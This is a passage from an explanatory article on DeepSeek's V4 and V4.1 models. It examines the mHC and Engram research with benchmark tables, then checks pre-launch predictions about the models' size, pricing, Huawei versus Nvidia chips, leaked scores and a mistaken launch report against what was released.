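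A different objection is that repeated averaging makes the streams more alike, as *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) points out. With the 0.634 matrix, the difference between two streams shrinks at each step to about 27 percent of what it was. If the layers added nothing, streams of 10 and 2 would be 0.01 apart after five steps. Four nearly identical streams would be little better than one. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues more generally that the conditions restrict what the mixing can express, and proposes a different constraint.

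In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) at Huawei examined the official V4-Flash of 31 July and found that its streams had stayed distinct. The average similarity between streams after the first layer was 0.40, on a scale where 1 means that two streams point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The model avoids the averaging problem largely by mixing the streams very little. In the second half of the network, *B* leaves each stream almost unchanged.

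A typical step also uses only about two of the four streams. Zhao and colleagues counted them with a formula that accounts for uneven use. For example, if one stream gets 70 percent of the weight and the others get 10 percent each, the count is 1.9. But the favoured streams change from layer to layer, so DeepSeek could not simply have removed two of them. When Zhao's team let every step write to only its two strongest streams, the score on school mathematics fell from 96 to 58 percent. With three streams, it fell by one point.

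The team then switched off the mixing in parts of the finished model and measured how much worse it predicted ordinary web text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 1.9 percent without mixing in the last 21 layers and by 41 percent without it in the first 22, so the early mixing is evidently important to V4-Flash. However, when the team gave each early step one fixed matrix, the average of those it normally used, perplexity rose by 0.2 percent, so computing a new *B* for every token seems mostly unnecessary.

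Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, trained models of 15 billion parameters from scratch to test whether a model needs a given part. Removing the part from a finished model wouldn't show this, because training might have found another way to do the same work. The scores are averages over five tests.

| Residual path | Loss (lower is better) | Average score (%) |
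|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Four streams, free mixing | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Four streams, mHC | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Four streams, no mixing | 1.660 | 55.4 |

All three models with four streams clearly beat the ordinary one, but mHC did no better than the model without mixing. The same held at 30 billion parameters, where the two had equal losses and average scores of 62.9 and 62.8 percent.

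This can be reconciled with DeepSeek's finding that mixing was the most valuable part, because DeepSeek had measured free mixing, without the constraint. Zhang and colleagues repeated that experiment, with fixed weights for reading and writing, and free mixing again gave a large improvement. The improvement vanished when they added DeepSeek's constraint. The constraint that makes mixing safe apparently also removes most of its benefit, at least in models of this size.

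The same team also questioned the stability of mHC. To imitate the instability of training a bigger model, they trained models of 230 billion parameters at ten times the normal learning rate, which makes every adjustment far too large. The gradients under mHC jumped to about 1.9 million, while those of the model without mixing remained stable. The test suggests a risk but doesn't prove that mHC is unstable in normal training, because nobody would train a real model this way and DeepSeek completed a model of 1.6 trillion parameters with mHC.

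Zhang and colleagues propose a design with four streams and no mixing, in which the GPU also reads and writes the streams less often. It adds 2.4 percent to the training time of their widest model, compared with about 7 percent for mHC. Tencent had already left out the mixing in its four-stream Hy4-preview model, while DeepSeek kept it in V4.1-Flash.

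## The Engram memory paper, absent from V4 and used in V4.1

V4 does not have Engram, a memory module that looks up stored vectors for short sequences of tokens, although many of the writers who correctly expected mHC in V4 had also expected Engram. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026) explains how the module works and reports tests of it. The first version of the paper appeared on 12 January, three days after the January report, and Liang Wenfeng was again the last author. DeepSeek first put Engram into a flagship model in September, with V4.1-Flash.

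### Why a model might look things up

An ordinary language model has to work out the meaning of a familiar name every time it appears. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with earlier research that translated a model's internal state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into words. The state meant only a country in the United Kingdom after the first two layers, a royal title by the fourth, and Diana herself only at the sixth. The model used six layers to work out a meaning that hardly changes from one text to the next.

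With Engram, the model can fetch a vector for such a phrase, which is a list of numbers learned in training, from a large table. Predicting text from short sequences of words is an old technique, which the paper traces to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. Engram is new in combining this technique with a mixture of experts, so that the experts do less routine processing.

### From a phrase to a stored vector

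Suppose the model has just reached the last word of "Princess of Wales", and each word is one token. The software first converts the tokens to a standard form, so that "Wales" and "wales" count as the same token, with or without a space in front. This shrinks DeepSeek's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23 percent. The software then takes the last two tokens, "of Wales", and the last three, "Princess of Wales".

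A table with a row for every possible sequence would be far too large, because 99,000 standard tokens can form nearly a quadrillion sequences of three. Engram instead uses a hash, a fixed calculation that turns a sequence into a row number. In a simplified example, the three tokens have the numbers 7, 2 and 9. The software multiplies them by 3, 5 and 11 and adds the results, which gives 130. The table has 101 rows, so the software divides 130 by 101 and uses the remainder, 29, as the number of the row from which it fetches the vector.

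Other phrases can lead to the same row. If "cup" is token 18 and "tea" is token 6, "cup of tea" also gives 130 and row 29. Training on texts about tea then changes the vector that the model fetches for the princess. To limit this effect, Engram has eight tables for each sequence length, each with its own calculation and number of rows. In a second table, with 103 rows and multipliers of 2, 7 and 5, "Princess of Wales" leads to row 73 and "cup of tea" to row 80. Two phrases are very unlikely to share a row in all eight tables. The software joins the 16 fetched vectors, eight for each length, into one.

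This joined vector is the same wherever the phrase appears, so it may not suit a particular text. The Milky Way, for example, is a galaxy in one article and a chocolate bar in another. Engram therefore compares the vector with the model's current state and gives it a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{N(h) \cdot N(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here *h* is the model's state at the current token, which contains some information from earlier in the text, and *k* is a key that the model computes from the fetched vector. Both are lists of *d* numbers. *N* scales a list to a standard size, and the dot measures how well the two lists match, as in V3.2's indexer. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the fraction is 2, the weight α is 0.88 and most of the stored information is used. If it is −3, the weight is 0.05 and almost none is used. A low weight is useful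 when the phrase has another meaning in this text or when a different phrase has spoiled the stored vector.

The model then multiplies a processed copy of the vector by α, mixes in a little information from nearby earlier tokens, and adds the result to its state through the residual connection. Attention and the experts follow as usual. In a model with mHC, each of the four streams has its own α.

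The team examined these weights in a trained model and found that they were high at the ends of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". However, the model computes eight weights for each token, and the team displayed the ones that best matched such patterns, so the full set of weights probably fits them less well.

A single module worked best in the second layer. By then the model has applied attention once, so its state contains enough context for evaluating the fetched vector, and it has not yet used many layers to process the phrase. Splitting the same table between an early layer and a later one worked slightly better.

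### Tests at equal size

Adding a table gives a model more parameters, which usually improves the model however they are used, so a fair test has to take the table's parameters from another part of the model. Cheng and colleagues trained models of 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters. At each size, they moved inactive parameters from the experts to the table and kept the numbers of total and active parameters fixed.

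At both sizes, the best models had about 20 to 25 percent of their inactive parameters in the table. In the larger model, this reduced the loss from 1.725 to 1.711. The loss rose again with a larger share in the table, because a table cannot replace computation that depends on context. But even with about 60 percent in the table, the models did roughly as well as those with experts only.

The team then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens each, with 3.8 billion active parameters. To make room for a table of 5.7 billion parameters, they reduced the experts available to the router from 72 to 55. A third model had the same 55 experts and a table of 18.5 billion parameters, so it was larger overall but needed no more computation per token.

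| Test (%) | Experts only, 26.7 billion | With Engram, 26.7 billion | With Engram, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
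| HumanEval (short functions) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.6 | 48.2 | 46.2 |

At equal size, the model with Engram did better in every comparison in the table. Surprisingly, it gained more on hard reasoning than on trivia. The team attributes this to the lookup freeing the early layers for other work, as if the network were deeper. In support, they found that the Engram model's state at layer 5 most resembled the ordinary model's state at about layer 12. The similarity is suggestive, but it does not prove that the extra depth caused the better scores.

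The evidence on programming is weaker. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of three points is about five problems. The model with the larger table solved one more HumanEval problem than the model without Engram, and did slightly worse on MBPP. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the larger table needed more training. These results were a poor reason to expect Engram to make V4 exceptionally good at coding.

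In another test, the team switched off the table in the finished model. Its scores on factual questions fell to between 29 and 44 percent of their previous values, while its reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93 percent of theirs. On TriviaQA, its score fell from 50.7 to about 15. But the model trained without a table scored 48.8, so a model can learn most of those facts without one. A model with Engram evidently stores many of its facts in the table because it is available, and then depends on the table to recall them.

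### Long texts

Cheng and colleagues trained the models further on texts of 32,768 tokens and tested how well they could find and use information at that length. On a test that required returning more than one of several facts hidden in the text, the model with Engram scored 97.0 and the ordinary one 84.2. On another, which required following a chain of variable assignments, the scores were 89.0 and 77.0.

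A model that predicts text better may also handle long texts better, so the team repeated the comparison with an earlier copy of the Engram model whose loss equalled the ordinary model's. It still scored 97.0 and 87.2. This makes it more likely that the table itself helped, perhaps because attention no longer has to piece together common phrases and can do more to connect distant parts of the text. The benefit was small or absent on other measures. Perplexity on long code fell only from 2.49 to 2.44, and both models were already close to perfect at finding a single hidden fact.

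These texts were about a thirtieth as long as the longest ones V4 accepts. The experiment provides some evidence about how well a model uses a long text, but it did not test whether Engram makes it practical to process a million tokens.

### A table in ordinary memory

GPU memory is fast, expensive and limited. An Engram table can stay in the server's ordinary memory because its row numbers depend only on the tokens. The software can calculate the row numbers as soon as it has the text and fetch the vectors while the GPU is still working on the first layer. Experts would be much harder to fetch in advance, since the router cannot select them until the earlier layers have finished.

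To measure the slowdown, the team attached a table of 100 billion parameters to two small models and kept the whole table outside the GPU. The model with 4 billion parameters slowed from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second, or 1.9 percent, and the one with 8 billion slowed by 2.8 percent. If the result carries over to much larger models, a company could add many parameters without buying more GPUs to hold them. The models tested did not use a mixture-of-experts design, and the texts were at most 1,024 tokens long.

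### The prediction that V4 would have Engram

Within weeks, several articles treated Engram as a known part of V4. Introl, a company that installs GPU systems, said in *DeepSeek V4 Targets Coding Dominance with Mid-February Launch* that the model "integrates" Engram, and listed its expected architecture as "MoE + Engram". Under "Key Unknowns", Introl asked whether Engram would work as well at V4's scale as in the paper, but not whether V4 would include it. GMI Cloud, which sells computing services, presented the papers on mHC, Engram and V3.2 as describing a single system. Some people had also thought they saw Engram in the MODEL1 code.

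Many of the articles also credited Engram with V4's million-token context. Introl wrote that it would allow "efficient retrieval from contexts exceeding one million tokens". gaga.art said it would let V4 take in entire codebases at once. According to Digital Applied's guide of 14 February, *DeepSeek V4*, Engram would let V4 process a million tokens with about as much computation as 128,000. Wilson, in *DeepSeek V4 Explained*, credited Engram, mHC and sparse attention together for the long context.

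This was a misunderstanding of what Engram stores. Suppose a programmer gives the model 900,000 tokens of private code and asks about a function defined near the beginning. The Engram table contains only what the model learned in training, so the function's definition is not in it. The model has to find the definition with attention, and the KV cache still has to store information about all 900,000 tokens. Engram's lookup takes the same time however many rows the table has, but this does not reduce the compute needed to search the user's text.

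The word "memory" probably contributed to the mistake, since it can mean either what a model has learned or what it has just read. The jump from 84.2 to 97.0 in the long-text test, which Introl called the most significant gain, probably contributed too, but the model that scored 97.0 had a far shorter context.

The simpler prediction, that V4 would contain Engram in some form, was more reasonable. The paper came from DeepSeek, listed the company's founder as an author and appeared just when people expected a new model. Cheng and colleagues also called this kind of memory an "indispensable modeling primitive for next-generation sparse models". Much the same reasoning supported the prediction that V4 would use mHC, which it did.

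But Xie and colleagues had mentioned large-scale training inside DeepSeek in support of mHC, while the largest complete model in the Engram paper had 39.5 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues used mHC with four streams in all these models, including the ones without Engram, and trained them with Muon, a method for adjusting parameters that V4 also uses. This setup was a better guide to V4 than Engram was. DeepSeek's researchers seem to have treated mHC and Muon as standard by then, and to have been testing Engram.

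### What V4 has instead

The technical report, *DeepSeek V4*, mentions this kind of memory only as future work. DeepSeek says in the conclusion that it will explore "more sparse embedding modules" and cites the Engram paper. The phrase almost certainly refers to this kind of memory, because Cheng and colleagues called the module Deep Sparse Embedding when they presented the work at a conference in July. DeepSeek attributes V4's long context to compressed attention.

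V4 uses a hash that is easy to confuse with Engram. In most layers of a mixture of experts, the router selects experts according to the model's current state. In V4-Pro's first three layers, according to Glenn K. Lockwood's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a hash selects them by a fixed calculation on the token's number. The token "Wales" therefore always goes to the same experts in those layers, whether it comes from "Princess of Wales" or "New South Wales". The experts still process the token's current state, so their output can differ between the two. Engram does not select experts, and it would fetch different vectors for the two three-word phrases.

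The mistaken prediction persisted after V4's release. An online summary titled *DeepSeek-V4 Technical Report* gives the finished model's size and test scores but still lists Engram among its innovations. The makers of memU, a tool for storing a coding agent's notes, corrected their post *DeepSeek V4 Engram Memory* (2026) and admit that its first version, in February, wrongly said V4 would have Engram. The corrected post advises readers not to plan around Engram until a released model has it, although it also mentions V4.1-Flash, which does.

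### V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash on 10 September. It has 748 billion parameters, with 552 billion in its main network and 196 billion in Engram tables. Despite its name, it is much larger than V4-Flash. DeepSeek trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, which allowed the company to change the architecture.

The main network has 40 layers. The first 20 process the whole prompt. The last 20 need keys and values for the prompt, but the model computes these directly from the output of layer 20, so most of the prompt's tokens can skip them. This is why V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion active parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. This design suits coding agents, which usually read far more than they write.

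Several layers also share the same cached entries, and most entries now take about half as many bits. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs. None of this saving comes from Engram. At that size, the entries for a million tokens would fit in less than a gigabyte.

The Engram tables hold about 27 percent of the model's inactive parameters, slightly more than the best share in the January experiments. DeepSeek divided them equally between two modules, in the second and fifteenth layers, and made three changes to the design:

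- The software looks up sequences of four tokens as well as two and three. In the original tests, four-token sequences had made a small table slightly worse, but Cheng and colleagues had suggested that they might help in a larger one. The new tables are more than a hundred times as large as the one in that test.
- DeepSeek left out the step that blends in earlier tokens, because the small benefit did not justify the extra complexity.
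- A new training method for the tables needs less memory than Adam, the standard method that the team had used before.

Each module has 24 tables, eight for each of the three lengths. A table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers, so the two modules together have about 196 billion parameters (2 × 24 × 16 million × 256). During normal use, the software fetches the rows from ordinary memory in the background, as the paper had proposed. The tables take up 203 gigabytes in their original format. Unsloth's guide, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, explains how people who run the model on their own computers can leave the tables on a solid-state drive instead and load rows as needed.

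DeepSeek considered V4.1-Flash good enough to begin phasing out V4-Pro. From 14 September, it sent all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, and said it would do so until V4.1-Pro was ready.

How much Engram contributed to this is unknown. In the V4.1 paper, DeepSeek says only that it added the module "to strengthen model capabilities", and reports no comparison with a version that lacks it. The closest evidence is a set of scores for the three models before post-training:

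| Test (%) | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 68.3 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| BBEH (very hard reasoning) | 25.4 | 27.2 | 29.8 |
| HumanEval (short functions) | 69.5 | 79.4 | 76.8 |
| LongBench-V2 (long texts) | 44.7 | 45.2 | 51.5 |

V4.1-Flash scored 12 points higher than V4-Flash on the short factual questions. Engram's table of stored knowledge may have helped, but V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many parameters in its main network and was trained on 40 percent more tokens. DeepSeek attributes much of the improvement to better training data. V4-Pro, which has no Engram but more than twice as many total parameters as V4.1-Flash, still scored considerably higher on factual knowledge.

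On long texts, V4.1-Flash scored only half a point higher than V4-Flash. Engram may have helped while the smaller cache did some harm, or neither may have made much difference. To separate the effects, DeepSeek would have to train the same model again with the 196 billion parameters in additional experts, as Cheng and colleagues did with a much smaller model.

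## Other predictions about V4's size, price, chips and scores

Between January and April 2026, many websites published exact figures for V4's size, price and test scores. Some of these figures came from reporters with sources inside or close to DeepSeek. Others were guesses based on older models, and at least one set of scores was probably fake.

### Size

The South China Morning Post reported around 2 February, citing a source, that the delayed flagship would have a trillion parameters. That matches neither V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, nor V4-Flash, which has 284 billion. The source may have known about an earlier plan, or may have known only that the model was much bigger than V3.

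Introl, the GPU installer that had also predicted Engram, published two different sets of specifications before the launch. Its January article expected more than 700 billion parameters with about 40 billion active, which look like V3's 671 and 37 billion rounded up. *DeepSeek V4's 1-Trillion Parameter Architecture Targets Western AI Coding Dominance* (2026) gave a trillion parameters with 32 billion active and named no source for either number. Those figures almost exactly match Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so someone may have used that model as a template.

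Readers could have seen at the time that the second article was unreliable. It listed four test results from the mHC paper, but only one matched the paper. It gave mHC a score of 77.3 percent for school mathematics, while the paper reports 53.8. It also said that DeepSeek had already released V4's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, when there were no weights to download. DeepSeek later released them under the MIT licence.

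Predictions that V4 would have a trillion parameters continued until the launch. Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 Expected to Launch in Late April with Massive Parameter Scale* repeated that figure, with 32 to 37 billion active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4 Unveiled*, from the workstation builder HYPERPC, described a 600-billion-parameter model instead.

One prediction about size was right. Introl's January article, citing the website Geeky Gadgets, said that V4 would come in a flagship version and a faster, cheaper "Lite" version, which is a fair description of Pro and Flash.

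### Images

The Financial Times' sources said in late February that V4 would generate images and video. Hackermouse's *DeepSeek V4 leak*, an undated page that mentions events in March, said V4 would offer "seamless processing" of text, images and video. The April preview worked only with text.

On 21 August DeepSeek released an experimental model, V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, that accepts images. A programmer can give it a screenshot of a broken web page and ask it to fix the page. Each image counts as at most 384 tokens, so reading a thousand images cost at most 17 cents at early September prices. DeepSeek said the model matched V4-Flash on text and came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on agent tasks that involve images.

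The model still produces only text, so it doesn't match the Financial Times' prediction. The newspaper's sources may have confused reading images with generating them, or may have known about a different project.

### Prices

Introl predicted in its trillion-parameter article that V4 would cost $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens. The same article lists $0.27 as V3's input price, so Introl seems to have assumed that DeepSeek would charge the same for a larger model. In its January article, Introl expected less than $1 for input and less than $2 for output. Hackermouse gave a single price of $0.30.

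According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, V4-Pro cost $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output at launch, and V4-Flash cost $0.14 and $0.28. Pro's input price was more than six times the $0.27 Introl had predicted for V4, and Flash's was about half of it.

Introl had also predicted that V4 would cost 10 to 40 times less than Western models. At launch, a job that reads a million tokens and writes a million cost $5.22 with V4-Pro, $30 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $35 with GPT-5.5, so Pro was about six or seven times cheaper. Introl had exaggerated the gap by listing GPT-5.2 at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, though its own January article had listed them at $1.75 and $14.

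DeepSeek then offered Pro at a 75 percent discount that was due to end on 31 May, but made the lower price permanent shortly before that date. At $0.435 and $0.87, the same job cost $1.31, which brought Pro within Introl's range of 10 to 40 times cheaper than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Zieminski (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, found that some price-comparison sites were still showing the launch price, four times too high, in the summer.

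Input that DeepSeek's servers had already processed cost far less, at $0.003625 per million tokens. If a coding agent sent the same 200,000 tokens of code ten times, the first request would cost about 9 cents and the other nine less than one cent in total.

The second change raised the price. In June DeepSeek had announced that it would charge double during working hours in Beijing. TechNode still found the low Pro price in DeepSeek's documentation when the official version appeared in August. By early September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed Pro at $0.66 for input and $1.98 for output off-peak, and at $1.32 and $3.96 on weekdays from 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time. Even the off-peak output price was more than twice the old one. At peak times the million-token job cost $5.28, slightly more than at the April launch.

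heise online's *AI Model DeepSeek v4* had suggested in April that Pro's price might fall in the second half of the year, once new Huawei chips relieved DeepSeek's shortage of computing power. The price fell earlier than that, and then rose in the second half.

### Running V4 at home

Several websites claimed that V4 would run on a gaming computer. Introl said that two RTX 4090 graphics cards or a single RTX 5090 would be enough. In its January article, Introl credited this to *China & new AI model* (Wolfenstein, 2026), published on 11 January, two days after The Information's report. Nothing in that report supports the claim.

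The claim could not have been true of a trillion-parameter model. At four bits per parameter, a common way to shrink a model, a trillion parameters take 500 gigabytes, and two RTX 4090s have 48 gigabytes of memory. The mistake probably came from counting only the 32 billion active parameters, which would take 16 gigabytes and fit on one card, but the computer has to store the inactive ones too. Introl's hardware table listed smaller "distilled" versions of V4 for one or two cards, but DeepSeek had not announced any.

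Stewart (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Hardware Requirements*, recommended at least 48 gigabytes of graphics memory and gave two RTX 5070 Ti cards as an example, although these have only 32 gigabytes in total. Stewart acknowledged relying on "architecture projections" and not on tests. Introl and HYPERPC sell hardware or related services, and Stewart's site earns commission on some of its links. All three stood to gain if readers believed that V4 would run on equipment they could buy.

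V4-Pro would take about 800 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which is too much for a gaming computer. Flash comes closer to fitting. ModemGuides' *Running DeepSeek V4-Flash Locally* (2026) gives 81 gigabytes for the smallest version that worked in June. That version uses a little over two bits per parameter and needs 49 gigabytes more than an RTX 5090 holds. What doesn't fit on the card can go into the computer's ordinary memory, but on a typical gaming computer the model then writes only a few tokens per second.

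Flash can run much faster on a machine with a lot of ordinary memory. 0dev's *Running DeepSeek V4-Flash 284B MoE on Budget Quad-Xeon* describes a developer who ran the official 156-gigabyte Flash on a used Dell server with four processors and two old RTX 3090 cards. It generated 33 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Two gaming cards can therefore be enough for the smaller V4 if they are in a server like this one, which most gamers don't own.

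### Huawei and Nvidia chips

On 3 April The Information reported that V4 would be "able to run" on Huawei's latest chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026), citing the same report, said that DeepSeek had spent months rewriting parts of the model's code with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of the chips. TrendForce (2026) identified the chip as the Ascend 950PR and cited a report that demand had raised Huawei's chip prices by about 20 percent.

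The Decoder's *Deepseek v4 will reportedly run entirely on Huawei chips* changed "able to run" to "run entirely". These claims differ because a model that can run on Huawei's chips may also run on Nvidia's. Neither claim is about the chips used to train the model.

Training a model is harder than running it. A company training a model of V4's size has to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, and the chips have to calculate corrections to the model's parameters as well as its output. A finished model can run on one server or a small group of them, and if one fails, the company can send users to another. A company might therefore train a model on Nvidia's chips and run it on Huawei's.

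The prediction that V4 would run on Huawei's chips was right. Baptista reported for Reuters that, hours after the preview came out, Huawei said its whole line of Ascend "supernodes" (large groups of linked chips) supported the model. V4 also runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, where NVIDIA reported that V4-Pro generated more than 150 tokens per second for each user. It is less clear which chips DeepSeek's own service used in April. If the company was waiting for Ascend 950 clusters to relieve its shortage, it probably didn't have many yet.

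DeepSeek's technical report contains one piece of direct evidence about Huawei's hardware. In a large mixture-of-experts model, the experts are on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the right chip and back. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, and the data for one group travels while the chips work on another. If the chips would otherwise spend 6 milliseconds calculating and 4 milliseconds waiting for data, this cuts the time for a layer from 10 milliseconds to little more than 6.

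According to *DeepSeek V4*, the team validated this method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Ordinary use of the model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and some other work ran up to 1.96 times as fast. That other work includes generating the many attempts that a program scores during reinforcement learning, so the method is useful in training too. But testing one method on Huawei's chips does not show that DeepSeek trained V4 on them, and the code DeepSeek published for the method is for Nvidia chips.

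In August 2025, The Information cited three people who said that DeepSeek would use Huawei's chips to train some of its models. In December, it cited six sources who said that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Nvidia chips from the Blackwell generation for training. The American official who spoke to Reuters in February also said that the training had used Nvidia's chips, but *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* notes that Reuters could not learn how the official knew this.

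Huawei said in April that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash. The Jakarta Post's *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (2026) reported this as part of "the V4's training", without specifying that it was the smaller model. Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026) described the model in its headline as "built on Chinese chips", although the article's first paragraph says only that DeepSeek had adapted it to run on them. Gordon attributed a statement about training on Ascend chips to DeepSeek, but The Standard (2026) reported that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used.

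These accounts can all be true, because DeepSeek trained two models, each in several stages. One stage of Flash's training may have run on Huawei's chips and everything else on Nvidia's. Huawei and the American government both stood to benefit if people believed their versions, and only The Information had several sources. On this evidence, most of the training probably ran on Nvidia's chips, but nobody outside DeepSeek and its suppliers knows the proportions.

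### Leaked scores

In mid-February a screenshot on the social network X gave V4 a score of 83.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which would have put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 Benchmark Leak Fuels Talk of a New Coding King* explains why people soon decided the screenshot was fake.

The screenshot included a result on the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The best evidence about the screenshot came from Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, who said that V4 had not been tested on that part.

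Critics also argued that the screenshot's score of 99.4 percent on the 2026 AIME was mathematically impossible, because one mistake in 120 answers gives 99.2 percent and none gives 100. This assumes that the model answered each of the contest's 30 questions exactly four times. If it answered each one 16 times, 477 correct answers out of 480 would give 99.4 percent. The same kind of argument would rule out Opus 4.5's genuine score of 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, since no whole number of the benchmark's 500 tasks gives that percentage. Companies often average several runs, which can produce such scores.

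The actual scores were lower than predicted. V4-Pro scored 80.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified in DeepSeek's tests and 74 percent in CAISI's. LayerLens' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AIME 2026* reports 96.7 percent on the mathematics contest, equivalent to 29 of 30 questions.

Introl's figure of "80%+" on SWE-bench Verified was closer. Introl attributed it to DeepSeek's internal testing without citing a source, and said that V4 had beaten Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both long out of date. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 already scored about 80 percent, so anyone who expected V4 to compete with them could have guessed the number.

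Hackermouse listed V4's scores as 81 percent on SWE-bench and "90% accuracy in human evaluations". The screenshot had listed about 90 percent for V4 on HumanEval, which is scored automatically. Whoever wrote the page apparently copied the figure without knowing what the test was.

### An anonymous model mistaken for V4

On 11 March a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter with no developer named. Its profile listed a trillion parameters and a context length of a million tokens. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* carried a Reuters report on the speculation that followed. When Reuters tested the model, its replies described it as Chinese and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that appeared in replies from DeepSeek's chatbot.

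A week later Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, said that Hunter Alpha was an early version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro. OpenRouter now says the same on its *Hunter Alpha* page. Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher, leads the team that built the model.

The main evidence that Hunter Alpha was V4 was that it matched the rumours about V4, but the rumour about V4's size was wrong. If people had known V4-Pro's real size, Hunter Alpha's trillion parameters would have been a reason to doubt that the two were the same model. The guess was still understandable, because companies do test models under other names. Zhipu's GLM-5 had appeared on OpenRouter in February as "Pony Alpha".

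### A launch that had not happened

On 17 February the website Creati.ai published *China's "Year of the Horse" Begins with an AI Arms Race* (2026), which presented V4 as the leading model in a wave of new releases. Its table of "Lunar New Year 2026 AI Model Releases" listed V4 with Qwen 3.5, Doubao 2.0 and GLM-5. Those three had come out, but V4 would not be released for more than nine weeks.

The article said that people were still working through V4's "official technical papers". DeepSeek had not published a paper on V4, and the article's details came from the company's research on mHC and Engram and from "industry leaks" about the price. The writer seems to have assumed that V4 launched on the expected date and filled in the rest from earlier predictions. Readers who knew that the other three models were real would have had little reason to doubt that V4 was too.

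The table gives the earliest dated source for each of the main predictions, where there is one.

| Prediction | First source | Date | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek will train some models on Huawei chips | The Information | 29 August 2025 | Sourced reporting | Probably right; Huawei says its chips did part of Flash's training |
| The next major model uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips | The Information | 10 December 2025 | Sourced reporting | Plausible, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it |
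| Runs on two RTX 4090s | Wolfenstein, according to Introl | 11 January | Probably a mistaken inference | Wrong for Pro; Flash also needs a lot of ordinary memory |
| More than 700 billion parameters | Introl | January | Inference from V3 | Wrong as a description of either model |
| Costs less than $1 for input and $2 for output | Introl | January | Inference from older prices | Right for Flash; wrong for Pro at launch |
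| A trillion parameters | South China Morning Post | About 2 February | Sourced reporting | Wrong; Pro has 1.6 trillion |
| 32 billion active parameters | Introl | Before mid-February | No source; possibly copied from Kimi | Wrong; Pro has 49 billion and Flash 13 billion |
| Costs $0.27 for input and $1.10 for output | Introl | Before mid-February | Inference from V3 | Wrong for both models |
| 83.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified | Screenshot on X | Mid-February | Probably invention | Wrong; DeepSeek reported 80.6 |
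| Generates images and video | Financial Times | 28 February | Sourced reporting | Wrong; an experimental version reads images |
| Hunter Alpha is V4 | OpenRouter users | March | Inference | Wrong; it was Xiaomi's |
| Can run on Huawei's latest chips | The Information | 3 April | Sourced reporting | Right |
| Runs entirely on Huawei chips | The Decoder | April | Retelling of the 3 April report | Wrong; it also runs on Nvidia's |
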